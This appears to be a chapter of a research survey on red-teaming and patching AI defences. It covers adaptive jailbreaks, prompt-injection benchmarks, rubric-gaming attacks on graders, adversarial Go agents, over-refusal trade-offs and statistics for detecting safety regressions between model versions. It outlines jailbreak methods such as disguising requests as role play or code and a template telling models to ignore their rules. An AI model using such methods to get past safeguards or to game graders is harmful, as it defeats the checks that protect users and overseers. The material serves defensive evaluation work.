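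*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trains a language model against an attacker that adapts alongside it, then uses three established jailbreak methods to generate new attacks on the trained model. The success rate of PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. TAP, a similar method, fell from 48.8% to 10.0%, and GCG, which uses gradients to find strings of text that defeat the model, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. These are real gains against attacks that could adjust their messages to the new model. But nobody redesigned the methods to exploit this particular defence, so the test was still incomplete by the standard of Nasr and colleagues.

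Even a well-designed automated attack can miss many vulnerabilities. On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since there were hundreds of them against one program, but it still means that a developer cannot treat an automated attack's failure as proof that a defence is secure.

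*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections until they get past a defence, discusses adding the rewritten injections to the training data of detectors of malicious text. This would help with more varied wording, but the benchmark would then run the same search against the retrained detector. The strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an AI agent may get the details of an action instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if an agent may pay only an account that the user named, an email that tells it to pay another account fails however it is worded. The protection covers only actions that such a rule can describe, but for those actions it does not depend on a list of past attacks.

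### A growing list of exploits for software repairs

Software patches, too, often stop the reported attack but miss others that use the same flaw. *P2Patch* gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016, its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path, but it compared the two as plain text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the intended folder's name. The developers corrected this more than nine years later. Until then, a test that replayed the original attack would have passed.

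P2Patch tries to find such gaps during the repair itself, using two AI agents:

1. The exploiter turns a report of a flaw into a working exploit.
2. The patcher edits the program until the exploit fails.
3. The exploiter attacks the patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same flaw.
4. If it finds one, that exploit joins the list of those the final patch must block, and the patcher tries again.

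Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds. Each new exploit e is added to the list and none is ever removed, so Eᵣ₊₁ = Eᵣ ∪ {e}, where Eᵣ is the list after round r. A separate program runs every exploit and records it as working, blocked or inconclusive. Tests that crash or time out are recorded as inconclusive because they could otherwise be mistaken for repairs. The controlling program also undoes any changes the patcher makes to the exploits and any changes the exploiter makes to weaken the software.

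In tests on 101 known flaws, the exploiter found a new exploit in 41 cases after the patch had blocked the first one. The rate did not fall in later rounds:

| Round | Patched programs attacked | New exploit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 (41%) |
| 2 | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| 3 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| 4 | 8 | 4 (50%) |

The later rows are weak evidence that the patches failed. Only programs that the exploiter had just broken went on to the next round, so those rows contain only a few flaws, the ones that were hardest to repair. The 41% may also be too high as a measure of truly different exploits, because the system rejects only exact repeats and relies on the exploiter's instructions to prevent minor rewordings.

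The list of required exploits can't be used to judge how good the final patch is, because the patcher has worked to block those exploits. The researchers therefore wrote separate exploits by hand and kept them from both agents. The official fix blocks 324 of these but not the other 66. The next table gives the average share blocked per flaw, counting a flaw as zero if the system produced no acceptable patch.

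| Repair method | Exploits the official fix blocks | Exploits the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no exploit to test against | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair until the first exploit fails | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| The same, plus up to four rounds of new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The rounds of new attacks account for most of the gain and did not lower the score for any flaw. They cost more, with the full system averaging $2.09 per flaw compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. P2Patch produced acceptable patches for 98 flaws. Each patch blocked every exploit on its own list, but 22 still failed against at least one hidden exploit that the official fix blocks.

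Working from an exploit can make a repair narrower. For one flaw, the first exploit led the patcher to close only one route, while the one-attempt method closed several. The exploiter then found nothing new, so P2Patch never widened the repair.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* looks for the same problem in software without published fixes. It examined 524 periods in which the defender's code did not change and the original exploit had stopped working. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still worked. Many of these periods come from the same sessions, and some include unfinished repairs, so the 18% does not estimate how often finished patches leave another exploit working. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, so its near-total success in that study's repeated rounds, described earlier, should be interpreted with caution.

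### Re-attacking repaired rubrics

A rubric is a list of points that an automatic grader looks for in an answer, such as a warning that a medical report ought to contain. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks and rubrics, then attack the rubrics before another model trained on them. The model attacks a rubric by writing an answer that scores as highly as possible while being as useless as possible. It also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, where full marks are 1, the system repairs the rubric, adding only criteria that favour the honest answer.

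After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. This rate makes the repairs look worse than they are, because an attack counts as an exploit even when the honest answer leads by only 0.15. In one setting, the repairs that the system adopted cut the average lead of a newly written exploit from 0.43 to 0.01. That overstates the improvement, because the system adopted a repair only if a new attack had a smaller lead than before. The repairs still had practical value, since adding the attacker to the training system raised the trained model's score from 0.506 to 0.533 on medical tasks written by physicians.

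Zhong and colleagues' loop for hardening benchmark graders gave better results against new attackers on one benchmark, but those attackers could not see the grader, whereas the rubric attacker can read every criterion.

### Does patching raise the attacker's costs?

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. If each patch makes attacks take more effort, enough patches might make most attacks not worth attempting. Nasr and colleagues' results don't show whether this is true for language models, because they gave their attackers ample computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. They accept that detectors have some value against unsophisticated attackers.

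The Go study's figures partly support the claim, since V9 was much harder to beat than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Against the original, 2,223 GPU-days of attack training produced a 97% win rate. Against V9, a slightly larger total of 2,434 GPU-days produced a 5% win rate, and even A9, with 7,337 GPU-days, reached only 59%.

This took a lot of compute, however, and most of it went into finding new attacks rather than training KataGo to defend against them. Fine-tuning KataGo took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training A1 to A8 for it to practise against took about 4,110, nearly 15 times as much.

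A new attacker beat V9 at 512 visits using 1,401 GPU-days of computing, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 spent on hardening KataGo, including the original attack. The usual comparison, which puts the attacker's share at under 5%, overstates its advantage. It counts all 28,296 GPU-days behind V9, of which 21,681 went on teaching KataGo to play Go before anyone tried to harden it. Searching at 4,096 visits instead of 512 could defend KataGo, but every move would then need eight times as much search.

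An attacker also rarely has to start from nothing, so the difficulty of discovering an attack offers no protection once someone has found it. The attacker that won 91% of games against V9 at 512 visits began as the original cyclic attacker and needed only 211 more GPU-days. The one that beat KataGo's May 2024 version started from a published attacker and needed 293 more. Attacks can also work on several targets. A9 won 36% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits without training against it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the larger-ring attack and then beat the same version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, with no computer help during the game.

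A successful attack puts an upper limit on the compute needed to break a defence, but a failed one doesn't show that breaking it takes more compute than the attacker used. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. The two new attackers that stalled at around 5% against V9 at 4,096 visits might have stayed there or been close to a similar jump. A developer who claims that a patch has made attacks need more compute should therefore report the least compute that a successful attack has needed, starting from what is already public, and how much effort went into looking for an attack that needs less.

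## Comparing successive versions of a language model

When a developer replays 300 stored jailbreaks against the old and new versions of a language model, the attack success rates can differ even if the versions are equally robust. Language models answer partly at random, the automated grader makes mistakes, and the two versions often run with different instructions and tools. The new version may also have a lower attack success rate only because it refuses more requests of every kind.

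### Random answers and a paired test

A chatbot normally picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, so a jailbreak that fails once may succeed on the next try. Most studies remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that real chatbots do not work this way, and that a model that looks safe in such a test can still give harmful answers fairly often in use. They recommend collecting several answers to each prompt under realistic settings.

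Small samples add more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. The common collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. A developer can learn more from a small collection by giving both versions the same prompts and looking at where the results differ, as in this made-up example:

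| | New version: attack succeeds | New version: attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: attack succeeds | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Old version: attack fails | 15 | 255 | 270 |
| Total | 42 | 258 | 300 |

The attack success rate rose from 10% to 14%. If the developer had used a separate set of 300 prompts for each version, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, ignores the 282 prompts on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally robust, each of the other 18 prompts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is

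p = 2 · [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3)] / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.008

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 18. The totals alone looked inconclusive, but the paired results are good evidence that the new version is weaker.

Two runs of the same version will also disagree on some prompts, so it is useful to run the old version twice and count the disagreements. Collecting more answers per prompt helps, but 20 answers to each of 50 prompts give less information than 1,000 independent tests, because an unusual choice of prompts affects all the answers.

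The paired test detects only a net change, so a split of 15 to 15 would hide any robustness negative flips among the 15 new successes. The developer can look for them by retesting each of those prompts several times on both versions. If a jailbreak fails in all 20 fresh attempts on the old version and succeeds in 12 of 20 on the new one, the new version is almost certainly less robust to it, regardless of how the average success rate changed. The retest should exclude the run that first drew attention to the prompt, because a prompt chosen for succeeding once will tend to succeed less often when retried.

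### What zero successes rule out

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these are a fair sample of the scenarios that matter, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

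A small success rate matters a great deal when the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing in all 100 trials of a test. Given 300 independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Some standard methods understate this uncertainty. A bootstrap, for example, estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results. If every attack failed, every sample contains only failures, and the estimated margin of error is zero. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, warns that its bootstrap intervals for capability tests can be too narrow when success rates are near 0% or 100%.

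Real attempts are seldom independent. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 99% by the 24th. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and nobody could have calculated the 200-attempt rate from the first-attempt rate alone. Anthropic published both, which lets readers compare versions at the number of attempts they expect from an attacker.

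### Did EvoDefense regress?

In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) report what they call a slight regression. Their system uses a guard model to rewrite suspicious requests as safer prompts for the chatbot. Another model scores the chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, and if the score is too low, the guard writes a new prompt and the chatbot answers again. The researchers varied the maximum number of these rounds. Against Qwen-7B-chat, a small open model, the jailbreak method AutoDAN-turbo succeeded 4.4% of the time with a limit of one or two rounds, 6.6% with five and 5.3% with ten.

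The test used 320 harmful requests, so these rates correspond to 14, 21 and 17 successes. Treated as separate samples, the results for two and five rounds differ by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +5.7. A paired test would be better, but it depends on how many requests succeeded both times, and the published table gives only totals. The possible answers are easy to calculate:

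| Succeeded at both limits | Only with two rounds | Only with five rounds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 13 | 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 4 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 14 | 21 | 0.31 |

The increase would pass the usual 5% threshold only if at least 13 of the 14 original successes had succeeded again. Even then it would be weak evidence, because it is the largest increase among the 20 combinations of four models and five attacks that Li and colleagues tested. Between two and five rounds, the success rate rose in six combinations, fell in nine and stayed the same in five, and the largest fall was 2.5 points. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

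The system's design also suggests that the increase is noise. The system starts another round only after the scoring model rejects an answer, so if the researchers had continued the same runs, every answer accepted within two rounds would have stayed the same. New successes could then appear only where the scoring model had rejected an answer that the final evaluation counted as safe. Otherwise, the increase must come from random differences between separate runs.

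The change from 4.4% to 6.6% is probably noise. With separate samples, the test would have needed about 1,700 requests at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Even a real difference could not show that a patch had caused a regression, because the guard model stayed frozen throughout the test.

These were replayed attacks, which AutoDAN-turbo had generated against the undefended model. In a separate test, the attack could adapt to the defended system for up to 20 iterations, and it succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 30.5% without a defence. The results of the two kinds of test differed much more for a rival defence, Semantic Smooth, which cut the success rate of replayed attacks from 39.7% to 19.4% but that of adaptive attacks only from 30.5% to 30.3%.

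### When the judge is wrong

Reading every answer takes too long, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, checked several such judges against human labels on 2,000 answers. The judge they chose, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 86% of the harmful answers and about 2.3% of the safe ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 23% of the harmful answers, so a study that relied on it would have missed most successful attacks.

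Write p for the true attack success rate, r for the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = r · p + f · (1 − p)

Judge errors matter most when the model is already well defended. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates, a true attack success rate of 50% is reported as 44%, which is tolerable. But a true rate of 1% is reported as 3.1%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. If the next version tripled the true rate to 3%, the reported rate would rise only to 4.8%.

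Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If an attacker collects 30 safe answers to a request, a judge with these error rates has about a 50% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its mistakes are independent. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand wherever possible, especially for attacks that use many attempts.

A developer could correct both versions' scores with the formula if the judge made the same errors on each, but often it does not. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks. A patch can also change the judge's errors by changing how the model writes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as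 a successful attack. If a patch replaced blunt refusals with harmless advice, such a judge would report a regression.

A test can overstate a new version's robustness when the defence resembles the judge. If the developer adds an output filter built on the same model as the judge, the filter removes every answer the judge would have flagged. The score is then perfect, even though harmful answers that both miss still reach the user. Beyer and colleagues suggest using several judges and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. When comparing versions, the people checking should not know which version wrote each answer.

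### Different prompts, tools and models under one name

Beyer and colleagues ran the gradient-based attack GCG against one small Llama model in several reasonable configurations. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the maker's recommended format, 85% with another common format, and 47% with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the user does not normally see). Differences this large could easily hide the effect of a patch.

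When the model and the system prompt change together, testing all four combinations can separate their effects. In this made-up example, each cell gives an attack success rate:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 4% |
| New model | 25% | 10% |

A developer who tested only the released combinations would see 10% both times. The model has become much weaker, but the new prompt makes up for it. Customers who use the model with their own prompts would not get that protection.

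Anthropic has reported regressions of this kind on harmful requests that didn't use jailbreaks. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models did, and that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the results. Anthropic also found some regressions in how the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the same prompt.

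How easily a model can be attacked depends on its tools as well as on the prompts. A single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A new version that can control a graphical interface may therefore be easier to attack than its predecessor, even if the model itself has improved.

Sometimes the tester isn't testing the intended model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Fable 5 refuses a request, it sometimes passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In one benchmark of long tasks, this happened partway through a task, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A jailbreak test that ignored the log could attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5, making Fable 5 look more or less robust than it is.

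Companies also change models after release, often without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out. The older models' scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) may come from later versions than those first released. Rerunning an old version is therefore safer than copying its published score, and keeping a frozen copy is safer still.

### Refusing harmless requests

A version can stop attacks by refusing too much, so every comparison also needs a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues give a good example, a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. They criticise another prompt, which asks for a phishing-style email to learn the warning signs, because a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it.

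OpenAI's biology tests show why both sets matter. The next table gives how often the model responded safely to two kinds of risky prompt, and how often it did not refuse harmless prompts.

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use, safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

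From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, safety fell by 1.5 points on both kinds of risky prompt, while wrongful refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. With the next update, safety improved a lot, but wrongful refusals doubled to 2.2%. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would see a small regression followed by a clear success, and would miss how each change affected biologists with legitimate questions.

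A low score can also reflect a refusal rather than a lack of ability. In its standard configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, which security staff use to confirm that a flaw is real. With the permissions OpenAI gives approved defenders, it completed 92%. For Fable 5, the testing company Vals AI published one set of benchmark scores that included the fallback model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Reporting both is a sensible way to keep refusals visible.

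General usefulness can fall too. Li and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that answers several randomly altered copies of each request. It cut the share of Qwen's ordinary answers that an evaluator preferred to a fixed baseline from 79.8% to 39.8%. With EvoDefense, the share was 78.0%.

### Reusing one suite for many patches

Each time a failure in the regression suite leads to a patch, the suite becomes a less independent test. Suppose 5% of jailbreaks of a certain kind succeed against a model, including 10 of the 200 in the suite. If the patch teaches the model to recognise only those ten messages, the jailbreak success rate on the suite falls to zero, while the rate for new jailbreaks of that kind stays at about 5%.

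As with held-back attacks, when the developer uses the score to choose between versions, the chosen version tends to look more robust than it is. For example, ten candidate patches might each have a true attack success rate of 5% but fail on different prompts. On a suite of 320 prompts, each score would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the developer picks the patch with the lowest score, that score will be about 3.1% on average, but the same patch would average 5% on a fresh set of prompts.

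Fresh variants of the stored attacks can reveal the first problem. The developer rewords or translates the attacks, changes their subject, or reruns the attack program to produce new messages. If the stored messages never work but their variants work 5% of the time, the model has learned to resist those specific messages rather than the attack method. A hidden test guards against both problems. A separate team keeps the prompts, reports only the overall result, and limits how often the developer may request it.

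With GPT-5.2, the share of prompt injections in simulated emails that OpenAI's faster "Instant" model resisted rose from 57.5% to 99.7%. But the test examples came from the same data as the training examples, and OpenAI says they do not measure how the model handles new attacks, so a separate test on new attacks was needed. For Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had not contributed any training data.

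Developers also tend to fill a test suite with prompts that beat earlier versions, which makes the newest version look more robust than it is. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks each succeed 20% of the time against both the old version and the new one. The developer tries each once on the old version, stores the roughly 200 that succeed and replays them on the new version, where about 40 succeed. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 20%, although the two versions are equally robust. Rerunning the stored prompts on the old version would correct the error, because about 20% of them would succeed there too. But if the attacker had tailored the prompts to the old version, a fair comparison would require searching for new prompts against each version.

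OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts came from the same source as the system card's fixed tests, part of the gap is due to selection, because the attackers behind those fixed tests were instructed to beat earlier GPT models.

A suite made of prompts that the old version failed also has little chance of detecting a regression, since the old version had no protection to lose on them. For its jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the prompts that every model, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. It has also retired some prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Both decisions make sense for measuring progress, but a regression suite should keep such prompts, because a failure on one of them would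 clearly be a regression.

### Published comparisons

The clearest regression in OpenAI's reports concerns GPT-5.2 Instant. When OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks from the public collection StrongReject, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% with GPT-5.1 Instant to 12.2% with GPT-5.2 Instant. This is unlikely to be chance, because even with only 100 prompts a gap this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 100. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to its automatic grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression on requests for help with illegal activity. It released the model anyway and promised to look into the problem for future updates. The slower "Thinking" model improved on the same test, with unsafe answers falling from 4.1% to 2.5%.

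Wei and colleagues compared older models under the same four attacks, with 500 samples of each. Cipher disguises a request in code, and Jailbroken uses a fixed template that tells the model to ignore its rules. GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM generate and refine many wordings, although it is unclear from the paper whether the search started afresh for each model. The table gives attack success rates for the models without any added defence.

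| Update | Cipher | GPTFuzz | Jailbroken | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | 77% to 57% | 16% to 89% | 12% to 28% | 52% to 77% |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 70B | 1% to 56% | 35% to 41% | 15% to 30% | 61% to 75% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.3 | 51% to 71% | 88% to 97% | 47% to 42% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo | 83% to 71% | 39% to 44% | 30% to 15% | 95% to 52% |

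The newer Llama models did worse in seven of the eight comparisons, in some cases by more than 50 points. Wei and colleagues describe Llama 2 as safer against all four attacks, but Cipher succeeded less often against the newer small model. They also describe the differences between Mistral versions as modest, although Cipher's success rate rose by 20 points. With 500 samples and rates near 50%, chance can produce gaps of about six points, so GPTFuzz's increase from 39% to 44% against the GPT models may not reflect a real change. Llama 2 may also appear safer partly because a weaker model can fail to follow a complicated jailbreak.

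Franco's automated attacks, described earlier, also succeeded more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, although he attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model. Later versions appeared more robust in comparisons on stored prompt injections. On a collection of attacks by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra. The Decoder reports that the rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts.

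OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards by replaying past attacks, trying variants of them and searching for new ones. It reports no material regressions on past jailbreaks. Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations of them produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Automated searches then found new jailbreaks that did elicit help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Running the target model for just one part of this search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The attackers could also read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see.

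### How long an expert needs

Attack success rates become less useful when nearly every stored attack fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of its staff, describes two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, though the team has still broken every model it has tested.

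The testers used a different kind of attack on each model. They beat the first with a public jailbreak they already knew, while beating the second took hours of work. The times therefore measure how long an attacker would have needed at each release with the help of earlier discoveries, not how much harder the second model would be for someone starting from nothing.

One measured time per model is also a very small sample. Suppose that two models are equally hard to jailbreak and that a tester is as likely to find a jailbreak in any one minute as in any other. The chance that the second model takes at least k times as long as the first is 1/(1 + k). For a ratio of 42, as between 10 minutes and seven hours, this is about 2%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Davies also mentions that one company's model might take 30 minutes and another's five hours. If those two models were equally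 hard, the second would still take at least 10 times as long 9% of the time, so ranking them would need repeated tests.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject of the request. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defending a particular area, rather than to the model's general ability. A patch that doubles the time for biology may therefore leave other subjects as easy to attack as before, or easier.

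Testers also improve, and Davies calls time a rough measure. Testers who take seven hours to break this year's model might have needed much longer a year ago, when they had less practice. To compare two versions fairly, a developer could randomly assign several testers of similar skill to each version, give them all the same public attacks to start from, and have them work in the same month. The developer should record testers who run out of time without success as, for example, "more than 40 hours", because dropping them would make the stronger version look easier to break than it is.

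## Whether repeated patching converges

Majumdar and Chavan give a short proof that repeated rounds of finding and patching attacks eventually end, provided that testing, repair and retention all meet certain conditions. However, real defences can fail every one of these conditions.

### A fixed list of attacks

Suppose that N attacks exist and that the list never changes. In each round, the developer tests the current defence and patches it against whatever the tests find. The model assumes:

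1. Discovery. While an attack still works, each round of testing has a probability of at least ε of finding it, whatever happened in earlier rounds. (Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation budget.)
2. Repair. By the next round, the patch stops every attack that the tests found.
3. Retention. Later patches never let a stopped attack work again.

For a system that answers partly at random, "stopped" can mean that the attack's success rate is below a chosen threshold.

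To see why the work ends, follow a single attack. In any one round, the tests miss it with a probability of at most 1 − ε. Once they find it, the developer repairs it, and retention keeps it stopped. It can therefore still work after t rounds only if the tests missed it t times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the N attacks still works can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

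probability that some attack still works after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the developer finishes eventually with probability 1.

Take 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01. To be 95% confident that no attack still works, the developer needs the bound to be at most 0.05. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough that

t ≥ ln(N / 0.05) / ε = ln(20,000) / 0.01 ≈ 990.3

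which means 991 rounds. (Solving the original bound directly gives 986.) A million attacks would need only 1,682 rounds, but 1,000 attacks that are ten times harder to find would need 9,904.

The small effect of N is a little misleading, because keeping ε fixed as N grows requires more testing. With 1,000 working attacks and ε = 0.01, the first round has to find at least ten of them on average. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a tester who tries one attack at random per round. The expected time to find all N attacks is then N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds. For 1,000 attacks, this is about 7,485 rounds, 1,000 of which are spent finding the last attack. If each patch instead stops a family of 20 similar attacks, the tester has only 50 families to find, and the same formula gives 225 rounds.

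The discovery and repair conditions can be weaker. If half of all repairs fail, the chance of finding and fixing an attack in a given round halves, and the number of rounds rises from 991 to 1,981, as long as the failed patches do no damage. The chance of discovery can also fall over time, if it falls slowly enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4 and so on, the tests are certain to find the attack eventually. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the attack has a 50% chance of never being found.

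A developer cannot use any of this to decide when to stop, because nobody can count the undiscovered attacks or measure how likely the tests are to find them. If ε is zero for even one working attack, that attack can survive any number of rounds.

### When stopped attacks reopen

The theorem needs retention, which earlier sections showed to be unreliable. The following calculation is an illustrative extension, not one of Majumdar and Chavan's results. Suppose that in each round a stopped attack has a probability r of working again, and let v be the share of attacks that currently work. Each round, the developer stops a share vε of all the attacks, while a share (1 − v)r reopens. In the long run these two flows balance:

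vε = (1 − v)r, so v = r / (r + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.001, v is about 9%, so roughly 91 of 1,000 attacks work at any given time, however long the developer keeps patching. The table shows the average share of attacks that still work, assuming that all of them work at the start.

| Rounds | With retention | Reopening probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 39.2% |
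| 500 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 991 | 0.005% | 9.1% |

After 100 rounds the two processes look almost the same, so early progress is little help in predicting where the defence will end up. The averages hold even if a single bad patch reopens many attacks at once, although the number of working attacks would then vary more from round to round.

Lowering r reduces the long-run share, to 1% when r = 0.0001. The training methods described earlier, such as mixing old attacks into each patch, are meant to lower r. A regression suite instead raises the chance of noticing a reopened attack. If the developer reruns every stored attack in every round, that chance rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. The long-run share of stored attacks that work is then 0.001/1.001, or about one in 1,000, even though r is still 0.001. The suite doesn't speed up the discovery of attacks that no one has stored.

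### When new attacks keep appearing

More attacks become possible when a model gets a new tool or a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). For example, many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with more made-up examples of a chatbot misbehaving than a short context window can hold.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for a growing list. If each attack keeps some chance of being discovered once it becomes possible, the developer eventually stops it for good, and eventually stops every attack up to any fixed length. But the developer may never reach a point where no attack works. If the developer stops attack 1 in round 1, attack 2 in round 2 and so on through an endless list, every attack is eventually stopped, yet infinitely many remain after each round. The result is therefore compatible with Vassilev's proof, which they cite, that no fixed set of guardrails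 can stop every attack.

Even slow growth in the number of possible attacks leaves a permanent backlog of working ones. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and one new attack becomes possible in each round. The number of working attacks settles at about 100, because at that level the developer stops an average of one per round, which matches the rate at which new ones arrive. After 10,000 rounds, those 100 are only about 1% of all the attacks that have appeared, and the percentage keeps falling, but an attacker needs only one that works.

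Patching that never finishes can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan also model a race between an attacker and a developer to find the same weakness. The developer finds weaknesses at one rate before an attack and repairs them at another rate after it. The attacker gives up once the product of these rates reaches a threshold, so doubling the speed of repair halves the testing needed. The threshold rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of searching for a weakness. When the product is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker wins half the time. The model assumes that the attacker knows both rates and weighs costs against gains, but many attackers probably aren't that careful.

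### Patching in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, if two players take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last move, their moves cycle from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. Each move beats the one before it, but none is better than the others overall.

A patched defence can cycle in the same way. Suppose attackers disguise harmful requests as role play, computer code or foreign-language text. A content filter can be strict about two of these disguises, but being strict about all three would make it refuse too many harmless messages.

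| | Role play | Code | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | gets through | stopped | stopped |
| Version 2 | stopped | gets through | stopped |
| Version 3 | stopped | stopped | gets through |
| Version 4 | gets through | stopped | stopped |

Each patch stops the latest attack, so a developer who tests only that attack sees three successes in a row. But each patch also removes protection against a disguise that the previous version stopped. Every version therefore stops only two of the three disguises, and version 4 behaves exactly like version 1.

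A regression suite would catch this cycle, but only at version 4, when role play starts working again. Version 3 passes on both of the attacks stored so far, role play and code. The suite cannot break the cycle by itself. The developer has to either accept more refusals or build a filter that can recognise all three disguises without adding refusals.

### Local, historical and global progress

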